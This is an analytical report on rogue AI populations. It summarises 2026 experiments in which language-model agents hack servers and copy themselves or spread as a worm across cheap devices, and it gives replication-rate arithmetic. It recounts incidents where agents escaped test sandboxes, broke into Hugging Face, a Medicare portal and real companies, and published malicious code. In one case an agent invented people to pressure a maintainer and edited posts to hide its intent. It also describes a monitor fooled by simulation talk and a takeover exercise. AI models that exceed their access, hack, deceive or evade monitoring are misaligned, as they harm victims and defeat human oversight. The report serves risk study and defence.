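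Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested hacking and self-replication together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Their agent started on one computer and had to break into a second and leave a working AI model there, along with the software that lets it act. A run succeeded if the new copy answered questions. The open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model instead.

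| Model | Runs | Took full control of the target | Left a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | 25 | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion | 31 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | 48 | 58% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 97% | 81% |

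Claude Opus 4 took control of the target every time but left a working copy in only two of 36 runs. Nine months later, Opus 4.6 left a working copy almost every time it took control. OpenAI's models also improved, from no successes with GPT-5 to a 33% success rate with GPT-5.4.

These rates leave out runs in which the model refused. The largest Qwen model refused in 77 of its 124 runs, so its success rate across all runs was about 7%. But refusals offer little protection here, because anyone with the weights can train the model not to refuse.

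Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They gave one instruction to the 27-billion-parameter model on a computer in Canada, and it spread through machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help. They stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working. In separate trials with the largest Qwen model, the success rate was 19% for the original, 9% for the first copy and 6% for the next. The targets differed at each stage, so the decline does not show that copies get worse.

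Even 6% could be enough for growth. Computer copies have a reproduction number much as infections do:

new copies per copy = attempts before removal × chance that an attempt succeeds

At a 6% success rate, a copy needs about 17 attempts to produce one new copy. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. In ten days, a copy could make at least 240 attempts, which would produce about 14 new copies.

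But the copies would first have to find 240 suitable targets. Each needs a powerful GPU, a connection the attacker can reach, and a flaw the model can exploit. Air and colleagues think a shortage of such machines is probably the main limit on replication outside the laboratory. They told their agent which machine to attack, gave each target a single simple flaw and installed no defences. An agent searching the internet would fail far more often, and most of its failures would come before the stage the 6% figure covers.

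File size is another obstacle, since the largest Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes. Security experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving that much data across a monitored company network would probably attract attention, and one of them thought that a model as powerful as Mythos could not feasibly replicate. Air and colleagues reply that AI companies move large files all the time, so the traffic may not look strange on the networks that have the best GPUs.

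The experiment measured what models can do when someone tells them to replicate. A criminal needs only that capability, but a rogue AI population could start without human help only if models also had some drive to spread. Air and colleagues describe an earlier study in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when the system they were running came under pressure. Such behaviour usually occurs only in particular situations, and Air and colleagues accept that current systems may have no lasting drive to replicate.

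### A worm for television boxes

Most homes have no powerful GPU, but many have cheap devices that nobody updates. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), who both work at Anthropic, studied whether small models could spread through these devices. They ran several separate tests, which press reports sometimes merged into one.

In the first test, a model with 9 billion parameters had to get another small model running on nine kinds of hardware, and it succeeded on eight. This step is the hardest for ordinary malware because devices differ so much. When new copies of the model could read notes left by earlier ones, the success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones, with no change to the model's weights. Advice from a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did not help, according to 华尔街见闻's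 *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese news report on the study. The small model failed to ask the right questions, which was also one explanation for why novices gained so little from AI in the virus-making trial.

In another test, Zhou and Freeman examined whether cheap devices could run a larger model. They bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes for about $55 each and divided a 26-billion-parameter model among them, because no single box had enough memory to hold it. The model ran, but produced only 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. The researchers set up the system themselves, so the test doesn't show whether an AI could do so.

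The replication test used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, behind a firewall. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had to reach the other machines from an infected one and set up a working model on each. In four of five trials it got a model running on all eight, and in the other it reached seven. The smaller open-weight models could do many of the steps but could not carry them out in sequence.

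This seems to conflict with the May experiment, where a 27-billion-parameter model completed the whole process a third of the time, but the tasks were different. The May targets were ordinary servers with powerful GPUs, the kind of machine AI software is designed for. The October test used devices with very little memory and scored a worm by how much of the network it reached.

Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of 2026 if the models keep improving at their past rate. They expect a worm built on such models to spread slowly, with the number of infected devices doubling every few days. Defenders would struggle to stop it, since no single server would control it.

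If the doubling time were three days, a worm would take about nine weeks to grow from one device to 2 million. Defenders would have to clean half of the infected devices every three days to keep the number from growing. A three-day doubling time is slow compared with the hour or so per copy in May, but the owner of a television box rarely knows that it is infected and has no security team. So the endemic level could be high even though the worm spreads slowly. Prevention looks more promising than cleaning. Britain, for example, has banned weak default passwords on connected devices, which leaves a worm with fewer devices to infect.

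### What the critics say

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux and runs the software company CIQ, replied that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his reasons: the researchers' own software launched the AI programs with instructions to spread, and the target machines required no login. He considered the test "engineered to succeed" and said it still failed to support the headline. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register made similar objections.

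Kurtzer is right that there was no real hacking. Zhou and Freeman concede this and call their result an upper bound on what would happen outside the laboratory. But others had already tested real hacking. The agents in May and the worm on the 33-machine network both had to break into their targets, even if those targets were weak.

His point about agency is also true but matters less. If a person releases a worm and then loses control of it, its copies are as much a part of a rogue AI population as if they had escaped on their own.

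The objection about self-replication is the most damaging. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) points out that GLM-5.2 was too large for the imitation devices, so it directed the worm from a separate server. The model it installed on the devices had only 8 billion parameters and could not have directed the next round of copying. Switching off the server would therefore have stopped the worm, whereas a worm on cheap devices is supposed to have no central off switch.

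The May experiment produced true self-copying on expensive servers, and the October experiment produced copying onto small devices with a larger model directing the process. Nobody has yet shown a model that runs entirely on cheap devices and spreads between them. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes Zhou and Freeman's admission that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

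Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, took the study as a reminder to watch for thresholds in what models can do. That reading is sensible because the copying cycle fails if any one step fails, so a model can improve for months without completing it and then suddenly begin to succeed. The success rate rose from 16% with Opus 4.5 to 81% with Opus 4.6, which was released only three months later.

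### Small enough to hide

A copy that can hide on a television box cannot be very capable, at least with current technology. The available tests give a rough idea of what each size of model needs:

| Model | Parameters | Hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | A home computer with 4 GB of memory | Ran, but made basic mistakes |
| Gemma 4 | 26 billion | 15 television boxes | Ran at 0.39 tokens a second |
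| Qwen3.6 | 27 billion | One data-centre GPU | Hacked a server and copied itself in 33% of runs |
| Qwen3.5 | 122 billion | Two newer data-centre GPUs | The same, in 19% of runs |

The first row comes from Saxton, who put the model on the small computer that runs part of his house. He gave it three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It followed the rules, then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and does not exist.

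At the other end of the scale, Nolan reports that some leading closed models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a model that size would be a 5,000-gigabyte file and would need more than 60 large GPUs just to hold it in memory. Uploading it over a 20-megabit-per-second home connection would take about 23 days, compared with roughly half an hour for a five-gigabyte file.

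Speed is a limit too. A long piece of work for an AI agent can easily take a million tokens. Generating them would take under three hours at 100 tokens a second, but about a month on 15 television boxes. In that time, the owners might unplug some of the boxes, and the system the AI was attacking could change.

A population could try to make up for this with numbers. A criminal network called Kimwolf once infected more than 2 million devices, mostly television boxes and cheap routers. According to 华尔街见闻, Zhou and Freeman calculated that that many devices could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model, with roughly the combined output of 40 H100s, a common data-centre GPU. The published figures don't quite agree, since 133,000 copies at 0.39 tokens a second would produce 52,000 tokens a second, not the 80,000 reported. Either way, the computing power is small. At the prices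 Air and colleagues quote, anyone could rent 40 H100s for about a million dollars a year.

Large numbers also help with only some kinds of work. For example, 133,000 slow copies could send many fraudulent messages or try simple attacks on many machines at once. But the copies have the same weights, so if one lacks the skill for a difficult attack, the others usually do too. This suggests that a population confined to cheap devices has a fairly low harm ceiling, set by what a small model can do and what 2 million hijacked devices could disrupt together.

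This argument is weakest in its assumption that the population would be "confined". In the network test by Guan and colleagues, small devices could not run the worm's model, so they sent their queries to a few GPU machines that the worm had already captured. The small devices still gave the worm more places to survive and attack from. Removing the GPU machines would cripple such a population for a while, but the hidden devices could search for replacements. A population could also earn or steal money and rent computers. That would make it easier to find, and the computers' owners could cut it off, but it would need the larger model only while preparing a serious attack.

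The trade-off therefore limits the harm that hidden copies do on an ordinary day. It limits the worst case only if defenders can also keep the copies from gaining access to powerful computers, and the copies need that access only briefly.

### Whether AI can improve itself

A model's size matters less if smaller models keep getting better, and AI might speed that up through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors that then do the same. In a post reported by Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that one version of Claude could build the next with no help from people.

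Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, a test in which a model receives the code and data from a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test fifteen months later. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

The rise is striking, but the 26% is hard to interpret. Anthropic based it on ratings by its own models, and people supervised the work. In addition, much of a research project is routine, so a model could lead a quarter of the work without producing many of the ideas.

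In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the human method. Even with experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the problem. They already knew of the human method, so their scores are weak evidence that they can invent new methods.

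The first two models also overstated their results when they wrote them up. A researcher at a company can check the claim and discard the method if it fails, but a hidden population has nobody to do this and might install a change that made its copies worse.

The other obstacle is computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control* reports Anthropic's view that once models can fully improve themselves, progress will depend almost entirely on how much computing is available. If so, a population with the equivalent of 40 GPUs would keep falling further behind companies that have many thousands. Its hardware would also be worse than rented GPUs for this purpose, because chips that train a large model together have to exchange data constantly, and television boxes in different homes have only slow connections between them.

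A hidden population could still improve itself in ways that need less computing power. The small model in the October study got much better at its task just by reading notes, and Guan and colleagues found that giving their model the right technical information made up for much of what it had not learned in training. A population could share such notes among all its copies and adjust an existing model with far less computing than it takes to train a new one. These methods improve a model's performance without giving it the general ability of a much larger one, so the gains probably level off. A hidden population is unlikely to set off recursive self-improvement by itself while it has so little computing power.

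### Borrowing other people's progress

A rogue AI population may not have to develop better models itself. Developers with large data centres keep publishing improved open-weight models, and the population could download them as they appear.

The May experiment shows how much a new release can add. The 35-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 ran on the same single GPU, but Qwen3.5 took full control of its target in 36% of runs and Qwen3.6 in 81%. A population that switched to the newer model would have become much better at hacking without adding a machine. Switching also looks fairly easy, because some agents downloaded the model from a public website instead of copying it from the first machine, although nobody had suggested it.

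The benefit to the old copies of switching is less obvious. A new model has had its own training and may not share their goals. It might refuse to take part, as Qwen often did, or do something else. Replacing its own weights could therefore work against the old model's goals, and a cautious model might decline to do it.

Some agents would not have this problem. *Personality self replicators* discusses agents that copy a personality, stored as written instructions and memories, and rely on a separate language model to think. They become more capable whenever they switch to a better model. Their goals are in the files they keep, although a new model might interpret those files differently. A person who deliberately released a worm could also update it, as criminals already do with ordinary malware.

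Adopting new releases would also make separate lineages more alike. If five lineages with different weights all moved to the same new model, they might have similar weaknesses and behaviour, and perhaps count as one or two sources of risk instead of five. In the hazard model, N (the number of lineages) would fall while q (the danger from each) rose.

### A higher ceiling with the same number of copies

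Suppose that defenders hold a rogue AI population at 10,000 machines for three years. In the first year, its model can break into little except neglected household devices, so the worst it can do is perhaps disrupt some online services for a few days. In the second year it adopts a model that can get through a company's defences, and in the third, one that can reach the systems that run a city's water or electricity. The harm ceiling has risen twice while the endemic level has stayed the same, so defenders who count infected machines would see no change.

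Self-improvement would have the same effect but with less warning, because nobody outside the population would see the new model before it was in use. When a model is released publicly, defenders can at least download the same model and test it.

A rogue AI population can replace the abilities of every member in the time it takes to send them a file. A terrorist group can also acquire a better weapon without adding members, but Aum Shinrikyo spent years trying, and each follower still had to learn the work.

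The obvious reply is that defenders improve too, and the people with the strongest models and the most computers are on their side. Companies can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws, and Epoch estimates that open-weight models take six or seven months to catch up. The harm ceiling depends on the difference between attack and defence, so it need not rise if defenders use that time well.

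That works best for organisations that repair their systems quickly. The makers of cheap television boxes often stop issuing updates or never start, and the operators of old industrial equipment may be unable to shut it down for repairs. A population of rogue AIs looks for the weakest machines it can find, so average security matters less than the security of the neglected minority. If that minority includes a power grid or a hospital network, the harm ceiling rises with each model release even while most systems become safer.

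The population's harm ceiling could rise in other fields as well. Models that are better at hacking often know more biology too, so a population that could not plan a biological attack with last year's model might manage it with this year's. The yearly hazard would then keep rising, as in the doubling case. A government that meant to live with such a population would need to test every important open-weight release on the hardware that the population could plausibly obtain, and reassess the population's harm ceiling each time. While the ceiling was still low, the government would also need to build a way to remove the population quickly if the ceiling became too high.

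## Damage observed so far from cyberattacks and AI agents

Cyberattacks by humans have damaged power grids, hospitals and shipping companies for more than a decade. The worst cost billions of dollars, and society recovered from all of them. In 2026 AI agents also broke into real systems, but they have done much less damage so far. Evidence from the human attacks helps us understand what keeps losses down and whether a rogue AI population would face the same limits. The AI record covers only a few months, so it is easy to read too much into it.

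### A worm and a faulty update

In June 2017 Russian military hackers released a worm called NotPetya against Ukraine. It made the data on infected computers permanently unreadable and spread to foreign companies that did business in Ukraine. In *The Untold Story of NotPetya, the Most Devastating Cyberattack in History*, Andy Greenberg (2018) reported a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in damage. The drug company Merck lost $870 million, and the shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million.

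Maersk came close to losing much more. The worm wiped all but one of the roughly 150 servers that held the master directory of its network. The surviving server was in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected it before the worm arrived. With that server's copy of the directory, Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said in January 2018 that volumes had fallen by only 20% because staff kept cargo moving by hand.

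The other large loss was accidental. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines one at a time. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights.

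Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike update reached fewer than 1% of Windows computers. It did so much damage because airlines, hospitals and banks all relied on the same product and lost it in the same hour. Customers who used Apple or Linux machines kept working, so the variety of operating systems limited the damage.

The crash also left everyone's data intact. A hostile update with the same reach could have destroyed it, as NotPetya did. Maersk lost about $6,000 for each computer it had to rebuild. At that rate, an attack on 8.5 million computers would cost around $50 billion, five times as much as NotPetya. The estimate is crude, since most computers matter less than a shipping company's servers, but society could recover from even a loss this large.

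### Attacks on electricity

The first cyberattack known to have cut off electricity hit three regional power companies in Ukraine on 23 December 2015. According to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the SANS Institute and the American power industry's security centre, about 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours. The lost electricity was about 0.015% of Ukraine's daily consumption.

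Crews ended the blackout by driving to the substations and working the switches by hand. The companies had old equipment and staff who knew how to run it without computers. A more automated grid might take longer to recover, especially if its operators have never practised running it manually.

A year later, a second attack cut off about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity for an hour. In 2019 Joe Slowik of the security company Dragos re-examined the evidence and concluded that the attackers had wanted to do much more damage. They had apparently meant to disable protective equipment so that the grid would damage itself when engineers switched it back on. That part of the attack failed, so the small loss was partly luck and is only weak evidence for a ceiling on harm.

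### Why the losses stayed small

Backups, manual work and varied systems all helped people recover, and they would help against AI too because they work regardless of what kind of attacker did the damage. But Maersk had recent backups of almost every server except those that held its directory, which were supposed to back one another up. An attacker that adapts to each network would probably look for such a gap or attack the backups first.

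The attackers' own aims also limited the harm. Most criminals want money, so they need victims who can still pay, and they need to avoid attracting too much police attention. In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a pipeline that carried almost half of the fuel used on the American east coast. DarkSide, the gang responsible, said that it wanted money and did not want to create "problems for society". Governments hold back because the victim might retaliate.

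A rogue AI population that mainly wanted money or computers might show similar restraint. But nobody chose its goals to produce restraint, and it has no territory to lose, so restraint is the limit on past cyberattacks that people should rely on least.

These attacks have also killed few people, as far as anyone can tell. In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed 42 to 67 patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, between 2016 and 2021. Nobody noticed these deaths as they happened, and the researchers found them by comparing death rates in hospitals before and during attacks.

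### The tail of cyber losses

Most research on the size of cyber incidents counts stolen personal records, because companies often have to report these thefts. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette, 2010) found a power law with an exponent α of about 1.7, close to the value for epidemics. *The extreme risk of personal data breaches and the erosion of privacy* (Spencer Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2016) found an even heavier tail, with α falling from 1.57 in 2007 to 1.37 in 2015.

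Their later paper also estimated a ceiling of about 200 million records in one breach, which they expected to rise by half over five years. Within two years, Yahoo had admitted that a single theft in 2013 had exposed 3 billion accounts, fifteen times that ceiling. The estimate was therefore already wrong when they published it. They had fitted the curve carefully, but only to reported breaches, and Yahoo had not yet reported this one.

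*Hype and Heavy Tails* (2016), by Benjamin Edwards, Steven Hofmeyr and Stephanie Forrest, is less alarming. They fitted a log-normal curve to ten years of American data breaches and found no growth in size or frequency. As with epidemics, the two curves differ most for the largest events, where there is the least data.

Stolen records are also a poor measure of harm. In *Examining the costs and causes of cyber incidents* (2016), Sasha Romanosky found that a typical incident cost the company less than $200,000, or about 0.4% of its yearly revenue. If costs rise more slowly than the number of records, the tail for money is thinner than the tail for records. Suppose that cost is proportional to the number of records raised to the power b. Then

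α for cost = 1 + (α for records − 1) ÷ b

If α is 1.6 for records and b is 0.5, meaning that a breach of a hundred times as many records costs ten times as much, then α for cost is 2.2. The harm ceiling largely determines the average when α is 1.6 but has much less effect when α is 2.2. Studies of stolen records therefore can't be used to determine how bad the worst disruption might be.

Insurers use scenarios to estimate how much damage a cyberattack could cause. In 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies modelled an attack that disrupts payments around the world. Their central estimate was that the world economy would lose $3.5 trillion of output over five years. The estimates ranged from $2.2 trillion for the mildest version of the attack to $16 trillion for the most extreme.

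The central figure, $3.5 trillion, is about 350 times the damage from NotPetya. The two aren't strictly comparable, because the central figure measures lost output and the NotPetya figure is mostly losses that companies reported. The central figure also depends on untested assumptions about how far the disruption would spread. Still, $3.5 trillion is under 1% of what the world produces in five years, and $16 trillion is about 3%. A government would consider either loss a disaster, but it would survive and be able to respond to another.

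### A blackout that lasts for weeks

An attack on electricity could be worse, because almost everything people would use to recover needs power. Pumps for water and sewage stop when their generators run out of fuel, and filling stations can't supply more without electricity. Refrigerated food and medicines spoil, and phone networks fail. Repair crews also need fuel, water and phones, so a long blackout slows repairs to the grid. If the attack also destroys large transformers, replacements can take a year or more to arrive.

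No recorded cyberattack has done anything like this. The best evidence for the rough scale of the harm comes from accidents and storms. In August 2003, a fault cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, most of them for a day or two. In *Lights Out* (2012), Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that the blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City.

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, and engineers took about eleven months to restore power to everyone. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths by the following February, or about 1 in 1,100 of the population. The same death rate across the United States would mean about 300,000 deaths. The storm itself caused part of the harm, so that figure is too high for a blackout alone. But Puerto Rico also received fuel, food and engineers from outside, and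 a whole country without power would have fewer sources of help.

A death toll of 300,000 would be a hundred times that of 9/11, though still far from an unrecoverable loss. The ceiling on harm depends heavily on whether help can arrive. One AI lineage with copies in many countries could attack several grids in the same hour, and each country would then need its engineers and spare parts at home. Such an attack is much harder because grids use different equipment. But nobody has had to recover from one, and the limits on past cyberattacks give little idea of how long recovery would take.

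### The Hugging Face intrusion

The AI agents of 2026 caused no damage on this scale. In July, Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, found an intruder in part of its internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intruder as an autonomous AI system that carried out many thousands of actions and moved through several groups of machines over a weekend. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the AI system was its own.

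OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, broke out of an isolated test environment. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them.

The attacking models reached a limited set of internal data and several passwords or keys. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models that other developers download. Such changes could have spread the damage much further. The attacking models also got into four accounts on other services. They relayed the attack through one, stored data in another and only read the other two.

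Hugging Face detected the activity and stopped it, then rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen keys. OpenAI deactivated the prototype and restricted access to it. Neither company reported that any copy of a model was still running. However, Fortune (2026) reported in September that the agents had reached a dozen websites beyond those first identified, and that one user's access key had ended up in a log that anyone could read.

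### The Medicare portal

On 19 June an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Australia's Medicare health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from documents released in parliament. The agent read parts of internal program files, copied some data that was not public, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, deleted anything or kept access afterwards.

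Nobody noticed the Medicare breach at the time. OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August, after searching billions of agent runs, and emailed Services Australia on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff first saw it a day and a half later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that agents may have compromised three more government systems.

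The Australian agent did little damage, but the case is troubling because nobody had asked it to hack anything. Anthropic has argued that its own models are unlikely to carry out a cyberattack in ordinary use without being told to. The case does not refute this, because the agent came from another company and lacked the safeguards of a public product, but it does show that an ordinary research task can lead an agent to hack.

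### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents, described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and a second search found a fourth. In each, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but it had been given access by mistake.

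| Model | What it did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target | Reached several hundred rows of data and deleted some records; carried on after recognising that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public library of code | Fifteen systems ran it, and the model used one to get into a security company's database; the library removed the software after about an hour |
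| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company | Stopped when it realised that the company was real |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems when it could not abandon its task | No more severe than the others, on Anthropic's first assessment |

None of the models copied itself anywhere. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

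The research model's decision to stop is weak reassurance, because when Anthropic reran the episode from various points, the model usually continued the attack. In July, Anthropic had called the other cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its view, concluding that the models were explaining away good evidence to the contrary. When researchers edited Mythos 5's transcript to make it more obvious that the internet was real, the model acknowledged the possible harm and usually went ahead anyway.

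### The British case

*Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

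In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. AISI found no resulting harm. It shut down every run within an hour of its first security alert, but by then the agents had been active for about three days.

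One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, along with instructions for using its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts until AISI and the website's owners removed them. These were ordinary test runs that AISI could stop, but agents passed resources from one run to the next without anyone arranging it.

Anthropic found no concealment and no cooperation between agents in its own four incidents, but AISI saw both from the same model within a few days. Not seeing a behaviour in a handful of cases is therefore poor evidence that a model won't do it.

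### Whether "rogue" is the right word

Newspapers called all of these agents "rogue". AISI prefers "unsanctioned", and *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) uses "genie behavior", because a genie grants a wish exactly as worded, even if the person wanted something else. The comparison fits most of these cases, since OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face to pass a test and Anthropic's pursued only their assigned exercise.

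Others think this makes the incidents sound too harmless. OpenAI let researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and from the safety organisation Redwood Research read the full transcripts of the Hugging Face case. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, said the case felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Globaia's timeline of AI incidents. She noted that these agents had not tried hard to hide, and doubted there would be another warning as clear.

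For managed-threat doctrine, an AI system's motive matters less than whether people can control it. A system that breaks into a hospital's computers to complete a task does the same damage as one that intends harm. But every agent in these cases ran on computers that its developer or tester could switch off. In that sense none of them was rogue, so these cases provide little evidence about how hard a rogue AI population would be to remove.

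### What 23 cases can prove

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company rated two of the latest four critical and did not discover or disclose them for months. Together with Anthropic's four, that makes 23 cases, none of which caused a catastrophe.

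Suppose each case independently had the same chance p of becoming a catastrophe. The probability that n cases all avoid it is (1 − p)^n. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest value of p that the record cannot exclude with 95% confidence, which is about 3 ÷ n. For 23 cases, that is about 13%. So even if the cases were a fair sample, the chance of a catastrophe could be as high as about one in eight per incident.

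The true chance is surely much lower, given how little damage most of the agents did. But that judgement rests on knowing what they could reach rather than on the number of cases. At 23 incidents a year, it would take about 345,000 incidents without a catastrophe to confirm from the count alone that the annual hazard is below 1 in 5,000.

Counting more trials lowers the upper limit on the rate of catastrophe, but whatever counts as a trial, a record with no catastrophes still leaves room for about three in the next equal number of trials. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts and found no case worse than its four. If each transcript counts as a trial, the upper limit falls to about 1 in 160 million. But Anthropic will presumably do another 481 million runs, which at that rate would produce three catastrophes on average.

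The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, which they aren't. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests from one outside partner and involved the same mistake about internet access. OpenAI's models presumably share much of their training. If the 23 cases carry only as much information as five independent ones, the upper limit rises from 13% to 45%.

The known runs are not representative of what agents normally do. In some ways they are worse, because most involved hacking exercises with safeguards switched off. They are also much milder than an attack by a hostile population of agents would be, because the agents were trying to get test answers and made no particular effort to survive.

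The companies also decide what to publish. Agents from OpenAI made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki, and the public learned of it from outside researchers and Reuters. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's explanation that the case was "similar to the ones we'd shared". Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that existing American transparency laws would not cover such events. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection drawn largely from the companies' own reports, notes that many of those reports contain too little information to grade properly.

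Even if the companies disclosed everything, any list of incidents that people could read would include no extinctions, because nobody would be left to record one.

### What defenders can still learn

Small incidents are much better evidence about defences than about catastrophes, because a single failure, even an unrepresentative one, shows that a defence can fail.

Anthropic also replayed the Mythos 5 incident many times in simulation. The model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so they may behave differently on the real internet.

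Anthropic tested its monitoring in the same way. A new monitor that blocks actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour. Another, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the talk of a simulation misled it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes the company made over the summer, including stricter monitoring and stricter rules for outside test partners.

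Other weaknesses were institutional. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), found that procedures designed for malicious hackers had not helped officials recognise a new kind of incident. PM&C considered this more important than the immediate damage, and recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting with deadlines. In the British case, the outcome depended on a few careful people. AISI says that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several instances, and that human vigilance, rather than any technical barrier, made the difference.

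Hugging Face wanted to use leading commercial models to analyse the attack, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. It instead used GLM-5.2, the free model that later directed a worm in Anthropic's laboratory, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The analysis covered more than 17,000 recorded events and showed in detail what the intruder had done, but Hugging Face did not know which model it was, or whose, until OpenAI told them.

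## Scenario exercises and expert assessments of living with rogue AI

Nobody has seen a rogue AI cause a catastrophe, and a list of minor incidents can't show how likely one is. Researchers and governments therefore also use scenario exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and expert assessments, in which specialists judge the danger from tests and other evidence. Both can find weaknesses in a plan, but they can't measure the hazard, because organisers decide beforehand what the AI in an exercise can do, and specialists have to extrapolate from weaker systems.

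### What exercises can show

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked participants to act as the US president's most senior security advisers after a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential*, they above all needed to know who was responsible before they could shape an international response. That finding should hold however clever the imaginary AI was. A government that blamed the wrong country might retaliate against it. Hugging Face could not tell whose model had attacked it, even with thousands of recorded events. A government that wants to hold a rogue AI population to a chosen level also needs to distinguish that population's attacks from everyone else's.

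Well-known AI researchers and former officials were among the players in a Washington, D.C., exercise based on *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. In the exercise, the AI turned openly against people, which was the clearest warning the players could have hoped for. They shut down AI around the world and unplugged the servers, but this took a few months, and by then a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed at the end that they had lost, because the superintelligence would probably find some way to regain power.

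The exercise is useful evidence about delay, since even a slow worm could infect millions of devices in a few months. It is much weaker evidence that the hidden AI would win, because the players predicted that outcome rather than playing it out. If the organisers had assumed a less capable AI or a faster shutdown, the same players might have thought they had won.

### Twelve imagined disasters

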